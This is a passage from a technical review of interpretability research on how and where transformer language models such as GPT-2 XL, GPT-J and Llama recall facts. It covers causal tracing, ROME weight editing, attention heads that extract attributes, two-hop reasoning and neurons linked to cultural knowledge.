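|---|---|---|---|---|
| One full state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten MLP outputs | Last subject token | 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last subject token | Not given | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten attention outputs | Last position | 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

An effect at the last position in high layers was expected, since the model computes its prediction from there. Restoring the final state at that position brings back the original answer by construction. The new finding was a strong effect at the last subject token, about a third of the way through the model's layers. This token comes before the words in the prompt that ask for the attribute.

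Meng and colleagues' severing experiments supported the MLP modules' role in recall. When they severed the later MLP modules, restoring a state in the lowest layers no longer had much effect, but restoring one in higher layers worked almost as well as before. They saw no such difference when they severed the attention modules instead. As in the Quill Bridge example, the lower states seem to matter because they give the MLP modules above them a readable name.

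Meng and colleagues tested whether the last subject token stands out only because it is the last token with noise in it. When they also added noise to the token after the subject, the effects became somewhat smaller but stayed at the last subject token.

The decisive effect sometimes occurs earlier in the name. When GPT-2 XL recalled who made Windows Media Player, it was at "Windows", and for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it was at "Mitsubishi". In both cases the first word is enough to identify the company. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seemed to rely mainly on the title "Madame", which looks more like a guess about French people than recall of a fact about her. In another example, no part of the name had a decisive effect, and the model apparently inferred from the word "performing" that the subject played the piano, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee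 that the model recalled the fact.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) examined individual traces more closely and found that many lacked the clean separation between early MLP modules and late attention modules. The MLP modules also had a weaker effect at the late site. When the paper traced grammatical agreement between subjects and verbs, the MLP effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35, later than the attention effect at around layer 25. This second result helps the factual interpretation, because an early MLP peak would be weak evidence about facts if causal tracing produced one for every kind of prompt.

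The ten-module windows also blur the exact depth. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL, but instead of adding random noise it replaced the subject with a substitute fitted to disturb the model as little as possible. This located the relevant components more precisely and sometimes showed an effect from a single layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) traced 501 facts in the 28-layer GPT-J and found a similar structure. Attention in the earliest layers had a strong effect there too, probably because it assembles the name, but severing it did not shift the curve.

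### Writing a new fact into one module

Meng and colleagues edited the weights of these modules to test whether they hold the facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes only W, the second weight matrix of one MLP module.

The edit has three steps. First, ROME computes a key k*, the average list of hidden activations that the subject produces at its last token in a variety of contexts. Next, it searches for an output v* that would make the model predict the new attribute, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle. The search also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the tower remains a tower. Finally, it changes W so that k* leads to v*:

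W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C describes which activations tend to occur together in ordinary text, estimated from 100,000 samples from Wikipedia. For any other key k, the output changes by the correction v* − Wk* multiplied by

(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

This factor is 1 for k* and close to zero for keys that have little in common with it. For example, if C is the identity matrix and k* = (2, 0), a subject with the key (0.2, 1) receives 0.4/4 = 10% of the correction, and one with the key (0, 1) receives none. The matrix C adjusts the direction of the change so that the module's outputs for its usual inputs change as little as possible.

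Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL. They counted how often the new attribute became more probable than the true one, first on the prompt used for the edit and then on paraphrases of it. They also counted how often the true attribute remained more probable than the new one for neighboring subjects that share the true attribute.

| | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbors unchanged |
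|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Fine-tuning one MLP matrix | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Changing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

Fine-tuning also inserted the new fact, but it often changed the model's answers about neighboring subjects. The last row uses the method of Dai and colleagues, which barely worked on this model.

ROME's success also depended on which layer and token it edited. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and paraphrase results peaked at layer 18, close to the center of the MLP effect in the tracing experiment. Meng and colleagues took this agreement as confirmation that the traced modules store the facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) disputes this inference because editing layers where tracing shows little effect can also change a fact.

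Meng and colleagues conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, because outputs add up in the residual stream and earlier work had found that swapping layers changes a transformer's behavior little. ROME shows that one module can hold a new association, but not that training stored the original association in one module. Restoring single MLP outputs had almost no effect, which suggests that the model normally uses several layers to recall a fact.

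### How the subject's vector fills with attributes

If MLP modules recall facts while the model processes the subject's name, the vector at that point should contain many facts about the subject, not just the one needed to complete the prompt. When the relation comes after the subject, the model hasn't yet processed the words that determine which fact is needed. Geva and colleagues tested this prediction in 2023 and called the build-up of facts subject enrichment.

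"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" uses the attributes rate, the share of the top tokens decoded from a hidden state that appear in a list of candidate words about the subject, drawn from Wikipedia. For GPT-2 XL, these lists averaged 1,154 tokens out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, so random tokens would score around 2%. At the last subject token, the rate rose through the layers to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rates at the first subject token, the token after the subject and the last position in the input.

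Some of this information could have been in the token embeddings from the start, so Geva and colleagues measured them separately:

| Vector | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Best single token in the name | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Average over the name's tokens | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Last subject token, upper layers | close to 50% | close to 50% |

The embeddings contain some attributes, but far fewer than the vectors in later layers. A name such as Pietro Mennea splits into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and none of these pieces identifies the Italian sprinter on its own, so the model has to combine them first.

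The researchers tested what adds the rest by knocking out ten modules at a time and measuring the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLP modules cut the rate by about 88% on average, which would reduce a rate near 50% to roughly 6%, little more than the average embedding's rate. Removing attention modules cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern.

The 88% figure may overstate how many facts the early modules supply. In a related experiment, Geva and colleagues gave the later attention modules earlier versions of the vectors for words outside the subject's name. Attention produced an extraction event for about 5% of prompts when given the raw embeddings and for 59% when given the vectors from after layer 1. The first layer evidently prepares these words for later use too, so zeroing a group of modules that includes it could do general damage as well as remove facts.

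A substitution experiment gives better evidence that the model uses the information that accumulates at the subject's tokens. When the researchers replaced the vectors at those tokens with earlier ones, taken from the embeddings or from layers 1, 5, 10 and 20, the share of prompts with an extraction event fell by up to 50%. So attention needs the enriched version of the subject to extract the attribute, at least in many cases.

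Geva and colleagues also looked for facts in the values of individual MLP neurons. They inspected the top tokens of the 100 values that contributed most in each of the first 20 layers of GPT-2 XL. For the composer Leonard Bernstein, the top tokens of a value in layer 4 included "violin", "opera" and "composer". For the company United Launch Alliance, the top tokens of a value in layer 1 included "aircraft" and "rockets". The researchers picked these examples by hand and didn't count how common such values are. But the examples show that lower-layer values can carry information about a subject, even though such values rarely predicted the next word in the 2020 study.

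The attributes become easy to read only in later layers. For the hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens at layer 25 of GPT-2 XL included "Jr", "era" and "Architects", but nothing about hockey. By layer 35 they included "NHL" and "Rangers". The knockouts show that much of the necessary computation happens earlier, although the layers where the right words appear would, on their own, suggest that the model recalls this fact in its upper half.

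### Why the studies point to different depths

The type of model may explain the difference. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it reaches "Space Needle" before the relation, which would favor collecting attributes early. BERT processes the whole sentence at once, so this could happen later, at the blank.

Later results count against this explanation. Integrated gradients also pointed to late layers in a left-to-right model, the 32-layer Mistral-7B. *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) gives an example in which the model's knowledge neurons are in the middle and final layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found the early site in models that read in both directions. These masked diffusion models begin with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Park and Jo traced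 facts in two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, and in a left-to-right model of similar size for each.

All four models had an MLP site at the last subject token in the early to middle layers and a late site at the answer position, where attention dominated. Of the two diffusion models, LLaDA is more informative because it was trained from scratch, whereas Dream started from the weights of a left-to-right model. Effects at the early site were weaker in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence. LLaDA's peak effect was only 18% to 57% of its counterpart's, depending on confidence. The type of model thus affects how concentrated recall is, but apparently not where it is centered.

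The use of gradients doesn't seem to be the main reason for the late result in BERT either. Park and Jo repeated their analysis of the two diffusion models with activation times gradient and with knockouts of ten MLP modules. At the last subject token, both methods ranked the layers much as causal tracing did, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. This leaves the token position as the most likely explanation. Dai and colleagues scored only neurons at the blank, so their method could not have found an early site at the subject's name. The evidence is incomplete because Park and Jo scored whole MLP outputs rather than using integrated gradients on single neurons. Applying the original method to the subject's tokens in BERT would be a more direct test.

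Yu and Ananiadou found both depths within one model. They scored each neuron at the last position by how much its output v raises the log-probability of the answer w when added to the stream x:

score = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

This score is high only for neurons that contribute directly to the answer. In the 32-layer Llama-7B, these neurons were in layers 17 to 31. Setting just ten such MLP neurons to zero lowered the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 9.2%. Yu and Ananiadou then searched for neurons whose outputs match the keys of these late neurons and so help to activate them. They traced a chain from the late MLP neurons back to attention neurons in the middle and upper layers, and then to MLP neurons in the early and middle layers. A method that counts only direct contributions to the answer misses the beginning of this chain.

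| Study | Position examined | Method | Where the effect or pattern was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues, 2020 | End of a text fragment | Inspection of keys and values | Layers 10 to 16 of 16 |
| Dai and colleagues | The blank | Integrated gradients | Top layers of 12 |
| Yu and Ananiadou | Last position | Direct effect on the answer | Layers 17 to 31 of 32 |
| Meng and colleagues | Last subject token | Restoring ten MLP outputs | Around layer 17 of 48 |
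| Geva and colleagues, 2023 | Last subject token | Zeroing ten MLP outputs | Early layers |
| Park and Jo | Last subject token | Restoration, gradients and knockout | Early to middle layers |

The layers identified can also depend on whether neurons are scored by probability or log-probability. When Yu and Ananiadou used the increase in probability instead of log-probability, the selected neurons were only in layers 23 to 31. To see how this can happen, suppose a neuron in a middle layer raises the log-odds of the answer from −10 to −6, and another near the end raises them by the same amount, from −2 to 2. The later neuron adds more probability (0.76 compared with 0.002), but the earlier one adds more log-probability (4 compared with 2).

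The layers identified also depend on how neurons are selected. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) compared taking the top-ranked MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium with using a new method to find sets of neurons that matter together. Both methods selected 5% of the neurons, but the new one chose more from the first layer and fewer from later ones.

A smaller gap remains between the middle layers that Meng and colleagues emphasized and the early layers that Geva and colleagues emphasized in 2023. Both groups studied the last subject token in GPT-2 XL, but Meng's group restored modules while Geva's removed them. The fictional Quill Bridge shows how this can produce different peaks. Suppose the MLP module in layer 4 helps combine "Quill" and "Bridge" into a name that the modules in layers 10 and 14 can read. Zeroing layer 4 leaves the later modules without a readable name,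 so the probability of "Oslo" falls by 0.88. But restoring layer 4's output in a corrupted run may do nothing, because noise from the embeddings is still in the stream and keeps the name unreadable. Zeroing layer 10 lowers the probability by only 0.12, while restoring it recovers 0.76. Knockout would therefore put the peak at layer 4 and restoration would put it at layers 10 and 14, even though the model needs the early module to form the name and the later ones to supply the city.

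## What does attention do at each depth?

Given "Beats Music is owned by", the model predicts "Apple" from the vector at "by". Anything it recalls at "Music" can affect that prediction only if attention carries it to "by", since no other part of a transformer moves information between positions. The layers where this happens help explain why the model recalls facts at the subject's name so early.

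### One prompt, layer by layer

Because a position can't read from later ones, "Music" is the first position where the model can combine the whole name "Beats Music". In the early layers, attention heads at "Music" bring over information from "Beats", and MLP modules at the same position add attributes of the service. (Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention in Qwen models.) In layer 20 of GPT-2 XL, one of the value vectors that contributed most at this name had "Apple", "iPod" and "software" among its top tokens.

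Meanwhile, attention at "by" reads from "owned", so the vector at "by" begins to reflect the relation. Attention there draws on "Music" mainly in later layers. Geva and colleagues saw signs of this order in 2023 when they scored each position at each layer by activation times gradient. The word "owned" mattered only in the first few layers, while the subject's tokens mattered until deep into the network. Averaged over all their prompts, the subject mattered for about the first two-thirds of the layers.

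### Cutting the links to the last position

Gradients only estimate effects, so the same researchers also intervened by cutting attention links from the last position to one group of tokens at a time. They used about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly, and cut the links within a window of layers that they moved up through the model.

Cutting the last position's links to the subject in the middle to upper layers lowered the probability of the predicted attribute by up to 60% of its original value. Cutting its links to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in lower layers. The last position therefore receives the relation before the subject. The subject's information arrived in the same range of layers even when the relation came first in the prompt, so word order doesn't explain the order of the peaks.

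Part of the 60% drop isn't caused by losing information about the subject. In these models, cutting the link to the first token of the prompt harms the prediction whatever that token is, and the first token is often part of the subject. When Geva and colleagues left that link in place, the largest drop from cutting the subject's links was 40%. The effect of cutting the relation's links in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J fell from about 20% to less than 5%, but the two peaks still appeared in the same order.

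The researchers then cut the links to every subject token except one. The prediction usually survived when they kept the link to the last subject token. If they kept only the first token or the one before last, the probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. The last position therefore gets most of the information it needs about the subject from the last subject token, where the MLP modules have built up the attributes.

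### Heads that extract the attribute

Knockout can show that important information moves between two positions, but not what that information is. To identify it, Geva and colleagues counted extraction events, in which a module's output at the last position already favors the model's final prediction.

| Share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
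| Attention modules | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| MLP modules | 31.3% | 41.0% |
| Attention modules, links to the subject cut | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Attention modules, links to all other tokens cut | 31.5% | 45.6% |

In roughly 70% of cases, attention supplies the answer itself, in the same upper layers where cutting the subject's links harms the prediction most. This requires both the subject and the relation.

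When an extraction event occurred, the requested attribute ranked about 1,000th on average in the projection of the subject's vector. A few very poor ranks can inflate such an average, but the attribute is clearly much more prominent in the attention output than in the subject's vector, so the heads don't simply copy the vector's top item.

Some of this selectivity comes from the heads' own weights. With W_V and W_O for a head's value and output matrices and e(t) for the embedding of token t, the strength with which the head turns t into token a is approximately

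score(t → a) = (e(t) · W_V · W_O) · e(a)

Geva and colleagues computed this score for the heads in every layer with an extraction event. In 30.2% of the events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, some head had the correct attribute among its ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. For example, a head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL maps "iPod" to "Apple", and one in layer 33 maps "ito", the end of baseball player Barry Zito's name, to "pitcher". In GPT-2 XL, these pairs of token and attribute were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the attribute for at least 10% of the prompts, and the strongest pairs in their weights covered hundreds of associations, such as Helsinki with Finnish and Korean with Seoul.

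So attention modules seem to hold some factual knowledge as well as move it, though the evidence is weaker than for MLP modules. The score uses raw embeddings, whereas a head in the running model reads vectors that many layers have already changed. Words such as "Finland" and "Finnish" also have similar embeddings, so a head that mostly copies its input could produce some of these pairs without having learned them as facts. Finding a pair in the weights also doesn't prove that the model used it for a particular prompt.

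### Recall as a sum of partial answers

Geva and colleagues describe the last position as querying the subject, with the relation arriving there first and determining which attribute the heads extract. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found less selection. In their account, several components each promote many candidate answers, and the model outputs the right one because it is the only one they all promote.

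Suppose heads that read from "Beats Music" raise everything associated with the service, and heads that read from "owned by" raise the names of companies in general. With invented scores, the result might be:

| Candidate | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| iPod | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Google | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only candidates, the subject's contribution alone would give "Apple" a probability of 49%, the relation's alone 47%, and the two together 84%.

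To test this in a real model, Chughtai and colleagues split each head's effect on a token's score according to the position it read from. They used 106 prompts with ten relations, mainly in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and kept only prompts where the right answer was among the model's top ten. They found four kinds of contribution at the last position:

- Subject heads get at least ten times as much of their effect on the right answer from the subject as from the relation. They add the subject's attributes even when the prompt doesn't call for them. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball".
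- Relation heads have the opposite ratio. They raise many answers of the right type, such as countries, almost regardless of the subject.
- Mixed heads fall between these limits and do both.
- MLP modules at the last position raise many answers of the right type without favoring the correct one.

The model's runner-up answers are consistent with this. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, its top three predictions were "France" (the right answer), "Belgium" (a wrong country) and "Paris" (the tower's city, not its country).

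Subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP modules 30%. These shares exclude several components that worked against the answer. The researchers also removed each group's direct contribution to the output while leaving its effect on later components in place, which avoids the self-repair that distorts ordinary knockouts. The table shows how much each removal increased the loss, which is higher when the right answer is less probable.

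| Relation | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 250% | 710% | 375% | 207% |
| plays the sport of | 17% | 254% | 346% | 483% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 191% | 11% | 69% | 189% |

Every group matters for some relations, but none is consistently the most important. Removing the relation heads raised the loss for countries from 0.51 to about 4.1, meaning the typical probability of the right answer fell from 60% to below 2%. The same removal had little effect for macronutrients.

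The additive account and the querying account can both be partly true. Chughtai and colleagues found heads that read more from the subject when the relation called for the information they supply, but only a handful, all concerned with countries. In a larger Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the heads' roles were less distinct. One relation head raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only from the relation's words, because attention in earlier layers had already moved information from the player's name to those words. When the researchers cut that link, the head went back to raising the same set of sports for everyone.

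### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Attention can also copy an answer from the prompt, even when it conflicts with what the model has learned. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The 12-layer GPT-2 Small completed 96% of 10,000 such prompts with the false answer, and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia did so for about 70%.

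For each module, they projected its output at the last position and calculated the false answer's score minus the true answer's. The difference was close to zero in the first five layers of GPT-2 Small. In later layers it was almost always larger for attention modules than for MLP modules. MLP modules could still matter a lot for stored facts, because if one adds "Apple" to the vector at "iPhone" and a head later carries it to the last position, this measure credits the head.

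The heads that helped the true answer did so indirectly, by attending to the false answer in the prompt and lowering its score. They did little to raise the score of the true answer. Two heads, in the last two layers of GPT-2 Small, accounted for about 70% of all the contributions against the false answer. Multiplying these two heads' attention weight on the false answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. A similar change to three heads in Pythia also brought its share to 50%.

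Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated these experiments and found a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that the model knew, but without the false statement, GPT-2 Small's top prediction was the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. After correcting this, Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the main results for both models, but three further tests showed that the results apply in considerably fewer cases.

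Replacing the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", alone raised the share of true answers in GPT-2 Small from 5% to 50%. Much of the false answer's advantage had therefore come from the model continuing a repeated sentence. Strengthening the two heads as well cut false answers from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. In most of the remaining cases, the model gave a third answer. So suppressing the prompt's claim doesn't ensure that the model recalls the fact.

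The second test sorted the prompts by topic. More than half concerned cars or computers, where the product's name often begins with the company's, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". Strengthening the two heads made most answers true in only three topic categories, all with this naming pattern or something close to it. Ortu and colleagues had also reported that the true answer was already visible at the subject's tokens after the first MLP module, but this is poor evidence of very early recall if the subject's name contains the answer.

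In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't find a small set of heads that controlled whether the model gave the true or false answer. Switching off the head that most promoted the false answer, or strengthening the two that most promoted the true one, raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either many heads jointly control the answer in this model, or projection misses the few that do.

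### Why this order favors early recall

In layer 30, attention at "by" reads the vector at "Music" as it stands after layer 29. If no later head reads from "Music", an attribute that an MLP module adds there in layer 35 can't affect the answer. The last MLP module's output at "Music" can never affect the prediction at "by", because no attention module follows it. Learning to predict "Apple" at "by" therefore can't train that module to supply the answer at "Music". Earlier modules have more heads after them that can pass on what they add.

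This favors early recall at the subject, but it doesn't rule out late recall elsewhere. Attention could move the subject's identity to the last position, where an MLP module would supply the attribute, or the association could be stored in the weights of the attention head that reads from the subject.

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) reports evidence of such a late step in the 32-layer Llama-2-7B. The vector at "Mozart" is the same in "Mozart's mother is" and "Mozart's father is", so it can carry information about both Maria and Leopold but can't favor the right one. The paper traces contributions to the answer in 889 prompts of this form and finds two rounds of lookup. In layers 7 to 20, MLP and attention neurons at the name supply general information about Mozart. In layers 20 to 31, neurons at the relation and the last position combine that information with "mother"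 to produce "Maria", so even a simple fact may depend on knowledge at two depths.

### Two-step questions

The order of these steps is a bigger problem when one lookup depends on another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to identify John Lennon, the bridge entity, before it can find Yoko Ono. If facts about people are available mainly in lower layers, the model may identify Lennon too late to look up his wife.

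Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for both names in six models. They inserted a vector from the question into a separate prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents, then checked whether it wrote about the right person. They compared questions the model answered correctly with questions it got wrong even though it could answer each step on its own. The table gives the average layer at which each name first appeared, counting only the cases where the method found it.

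| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, right answers | Bridge entity, wrong answers | Final answer, right answers | Final answer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
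| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

The bridge entity appeared at the end of "Imagine", and the final answer appeared later, at the last position. This supports two lookups in sequence. The evidence that failures come from a late first lookup is weaker, because the bridge entity appeared later in failed cases in four models but slightly earlier in the other two.

In a second experiment, Biran and colleagues tested the explanation more directly. They took a vector from a later layer, put it back at the same position in an earlier layer and let the model continue from there, so that the earlier layers could work on the result of the first step. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and position. They tried every pair of layers and counted a question as solved if any pair worked, so these figures are an upper bound on what a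 fixed choice of layers would achieve.

The right answer was also present at the last position in 33% to 65% of the failures, so the second lookup often succeeds but another answer scores higher. Yu and colleagues identified a likely competitor. On 568 questions about people, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", Llama-2-7B gave the right answer 52.3% of the time and named the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother, 42.4% of the time. By the upper layers, the vector at "mother" already favors "Maria", because the question could have ended there. When the last position reads this vector around layer 28, the score for "Maria" rises directly. Only layers 28 to 31 remain to derive the right answer, "Leopold", from "Maria", and they raise its score by less. Yu and colleagues therefore only partly agree that the second step comes too late, since they find that it does take place but has too weak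 an effect.

They tried to fix this by adding an attention module that lets layer 6 read from the layers above it, followed by a second pass through the model. After they trained this module, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, with similar gains in three other models. Some of the improvement may come from the extra training on such questions. In one example, though, the module worked as intended and brought the vector at "mother" from layers 27–30 back to layer 6 at the last position.

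A model can get the same benefit by writing down the intermediate step. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the second lookup starts again from the first layer. Answering immediately is a harder test, but shortcuts can inflate the scores. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" just because the actress and the country often appear together, so they excluded questions whose subject and answer might have occurred in the same training text.

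*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided the problem by training models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. Without writing out the steps, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The number of layers was the same in both cases, so a shortage of layers can't be the whole explanation. How and where the model learned each fact probably matters too.

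Newer models do better on multi-step questions about facts they already know. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models from 2025 on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7% correctly, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. These scores show that the limit isn't absolute, but not how the models get around it. The models may complete each lookup in fewer layers or hold the same facts at several depths.

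## Where are the neurons that carry cultural knowledge?

Each fact in the experiments so far has a named subject, such as the Space Needle, and one right answer. By contrast, a cultural question such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in the UK?" contains no name that identifies the answer, and the answer describes what people usually do. A model might not recall factual and cultural knowledge in the same layers.

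Yamamoto and colleagues searched six models with 8 to 27 billion parameters for neurons that help answer such questions. They found fewer than 1% of each model's neurons, and masking these removed 59% to 80% of the model's advantage over guessing on their main cultural test. Most of these neurons were in MLP modules in the early to middle layers, much like those for facts. That result follows partly from choices made in the search.

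### How CULNIG selects neurons

The method, CULNIG (Culture Neuron Identification Pipeline with Gradient-based Scoring), uses multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, a benchmark about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. Yamamoto and colleagues used 12,701 questions on food, work and sport to find neurons, and kept 10,331 questions on education, family and holidays for testing.

For every question, CULNIG computes each neuron's activation times gradient at every token and keeps the highest value. A neuron can therefore earn its score at "snack" as easily as at the last position. The total over all questions is

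S = Σ P(y|x) · maxᵢ ( aᵢ · ∂P(y|x)/∂aᵢ )

where x is the question, y is the right answer and aᵢ is the neuron's activation at token i. The factor P(y|x) gives more weight to questions that the model answers confidently, on the reasoning that these carry more reliable information. But because of saturation, if a neuron adds a fixed amount to the answer's log-odds, a question's contribution is proportional to P²(1 − P), which is largest at P = 2/3. A question answered with a probability of 0.67 then counts about 15 times as much as one answered with 0.99, so the questions that the model knows best have little influence on the ranking.

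A high score could come from skills unrelated to culture, such as following the instruction to answer with a letter. CULNIG therefore scores each neuron again on the same prompts without the question, leaving only the instruction and the four options, and subtracts this second score from the first.

Another control is meant to exclude neurons that respond only to country names, which appear in every BLEnD question. The researchers had ChatGPT write 50 short reading problems, called CountryRC, with blanks for the names of countries. In one, Matthew applies for internships in two countries and hears back only from a company in the first, and the model has to choose the country where he worked. The model must follow the country names through the text but needs no knowledge of the countries. CULNIG discards the top 1% of neurons on half of these problems.

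Three invented neurons show the effect of both steps:

| Neuron | Score with question | Score without question | Difference | In top 1% on CountryRC? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to breakfast foods | 9 | 1 | 8 | No | Kept |
| Helps to answer with one letter | 12 | 11 | 1 | Yes | Dropped, difference too small |
| Responds to country names | 10 | 2 | 8 | Yes | Dropped by the country filter |

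The candidates are the 1% of MLP neurons and the 0.2% of attention neurons with the largest differences. Those that remain after the country filter are the culture-general neurons. Gemma-3-12B has 8,087 of them, or 0.7% of the neurons counted.

### What the models lose

Yamamoto and colleagues then masked these neurons by setting them to zero and tested the models again. For comparison, they masked the same number of randomly chosen neurons and averaged the results over ten draws. Each cell below gives the model's accuracy when intact, with culture-general neurons masked, and with random neurons masked, in that order. CulturalBench is a separate multiple-choice test of cultural knowledge, and CommonsenseQA tests general common sense.

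| Model | Neurons masked | BLEnD (%) | CulturalBench (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 8,087 | 64.2 / 37.9 / 63.6 | 78.1 / 62.0 / 77.3 | 79.7 / 75.1 / 79.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 14,273 | 61.4 / 40.0 / 62.2 | 81.3 / 69.8 / 78.3 | 80.9 / 79.3 / 78.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7,340 | 66.0 / 35.8 / 65.5 | 76.9 / 57.1 / 76.0 | 81.8 / 75.2 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,268 | 60.2 / 32.2 / 57.8 | 70.5 / 36.9 / 67.3 | 76.7 / 52.0 / 72.8 |
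| Phi-4 | 7,447 | 63.9 / 35.1 / 63.3 | 78.3 / 57.7 / 76.9 | 80.4 / 70.6 / 78.9 |
| Falcon3-10B | 9,282 | 58.0 / 35.5 / 57.6 | 71.7 / 56.8 / 71.1 | 79.7 / 71.9 / 78.9 |
| Guessing | | 25 | 25 | 20 |

The effect was fairly selective in Gemma-3-12B, which lost two-thirds of its advantage over guessing on BLEnD, 30% on CulturalBench and only 8% on CommonsenseQA. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding losses were 80%, 74% and 44%. Llama's accuracy on QNLI, which tests whether a sentence answers a question, also fell from 64.4% to 48.6%, slightly below guessing. The neurons found in Llama clearly affect much more than its performance on questions about culture. A conference poster by Yamamoto and colleagues describes the effect on general benchmarks as negligible, but its table covers only Gemma-3-12B.

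Two other tests cover etiquette and values. On NormAd, which asks whether behavior in a short story is acceptable in a given country, every model lost between 6 and 10 points. On WorldValuesBench, where the model predicts how people in a country answered a survey, four models got worse, but Phi-4 and Falcon3-10B each improved by more than a point. The evidence that the same neurons support cultural values is therefore less consistent than the evidence that they support everyday knowledge.

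The random draws match the culture-general neurons in number. A stricter comparison would also draw the random neurons from the same layers, or use neurons that score highly on an unrelated task, because removing hundreds of active neurons from one MLP module may do more damage than removing the same number from across the whole model. In Gemma-3-27B, CulturalBench scores varied so much between random draws (standard deviation 7.1 points) that the 11.6-point loss from masking culture-general neurons wasn't statistically significant. Some of the random sets probably included a few neurons that the model depends on heavily.

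The size of the loss also depends on how closely the test resembles the questions used in the search. The researchers also tested the models on BLEnD's open questions, asked in each culture's own language, and counted a response as correct if it contained any of the local annotators' answers. Masking the neurons lowered Gemma-3-12B's score from 51.1% to 42.8%, while random masking lowered it to 49.1%. Five of the six models lost between 16% and 25% of their original score, and Llama lost 53%. These losses confirm that the neurons do more than help the models pick a letter. But they are much smaller than the losses on BLEnD's multiple-choice questions, which cover the same topics, so part of the multiple-choice loss may be specific to the format.

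The neurons CULNIG finds also depend on the questions used in the search. When Yamamoto and colleagues ran it on half of the NormAd stories instead of BLEnD, they found 7,989 neurons in Gemma-3-12B. Only about a sixth of these (1,347) were among the original 8,087, though two random sets of these sizes would share about 57.

| Neurons masked in Gemma-3-12B | Number | BLEnD (%) | NormAd, other half (%) |
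|---|---|---|---|
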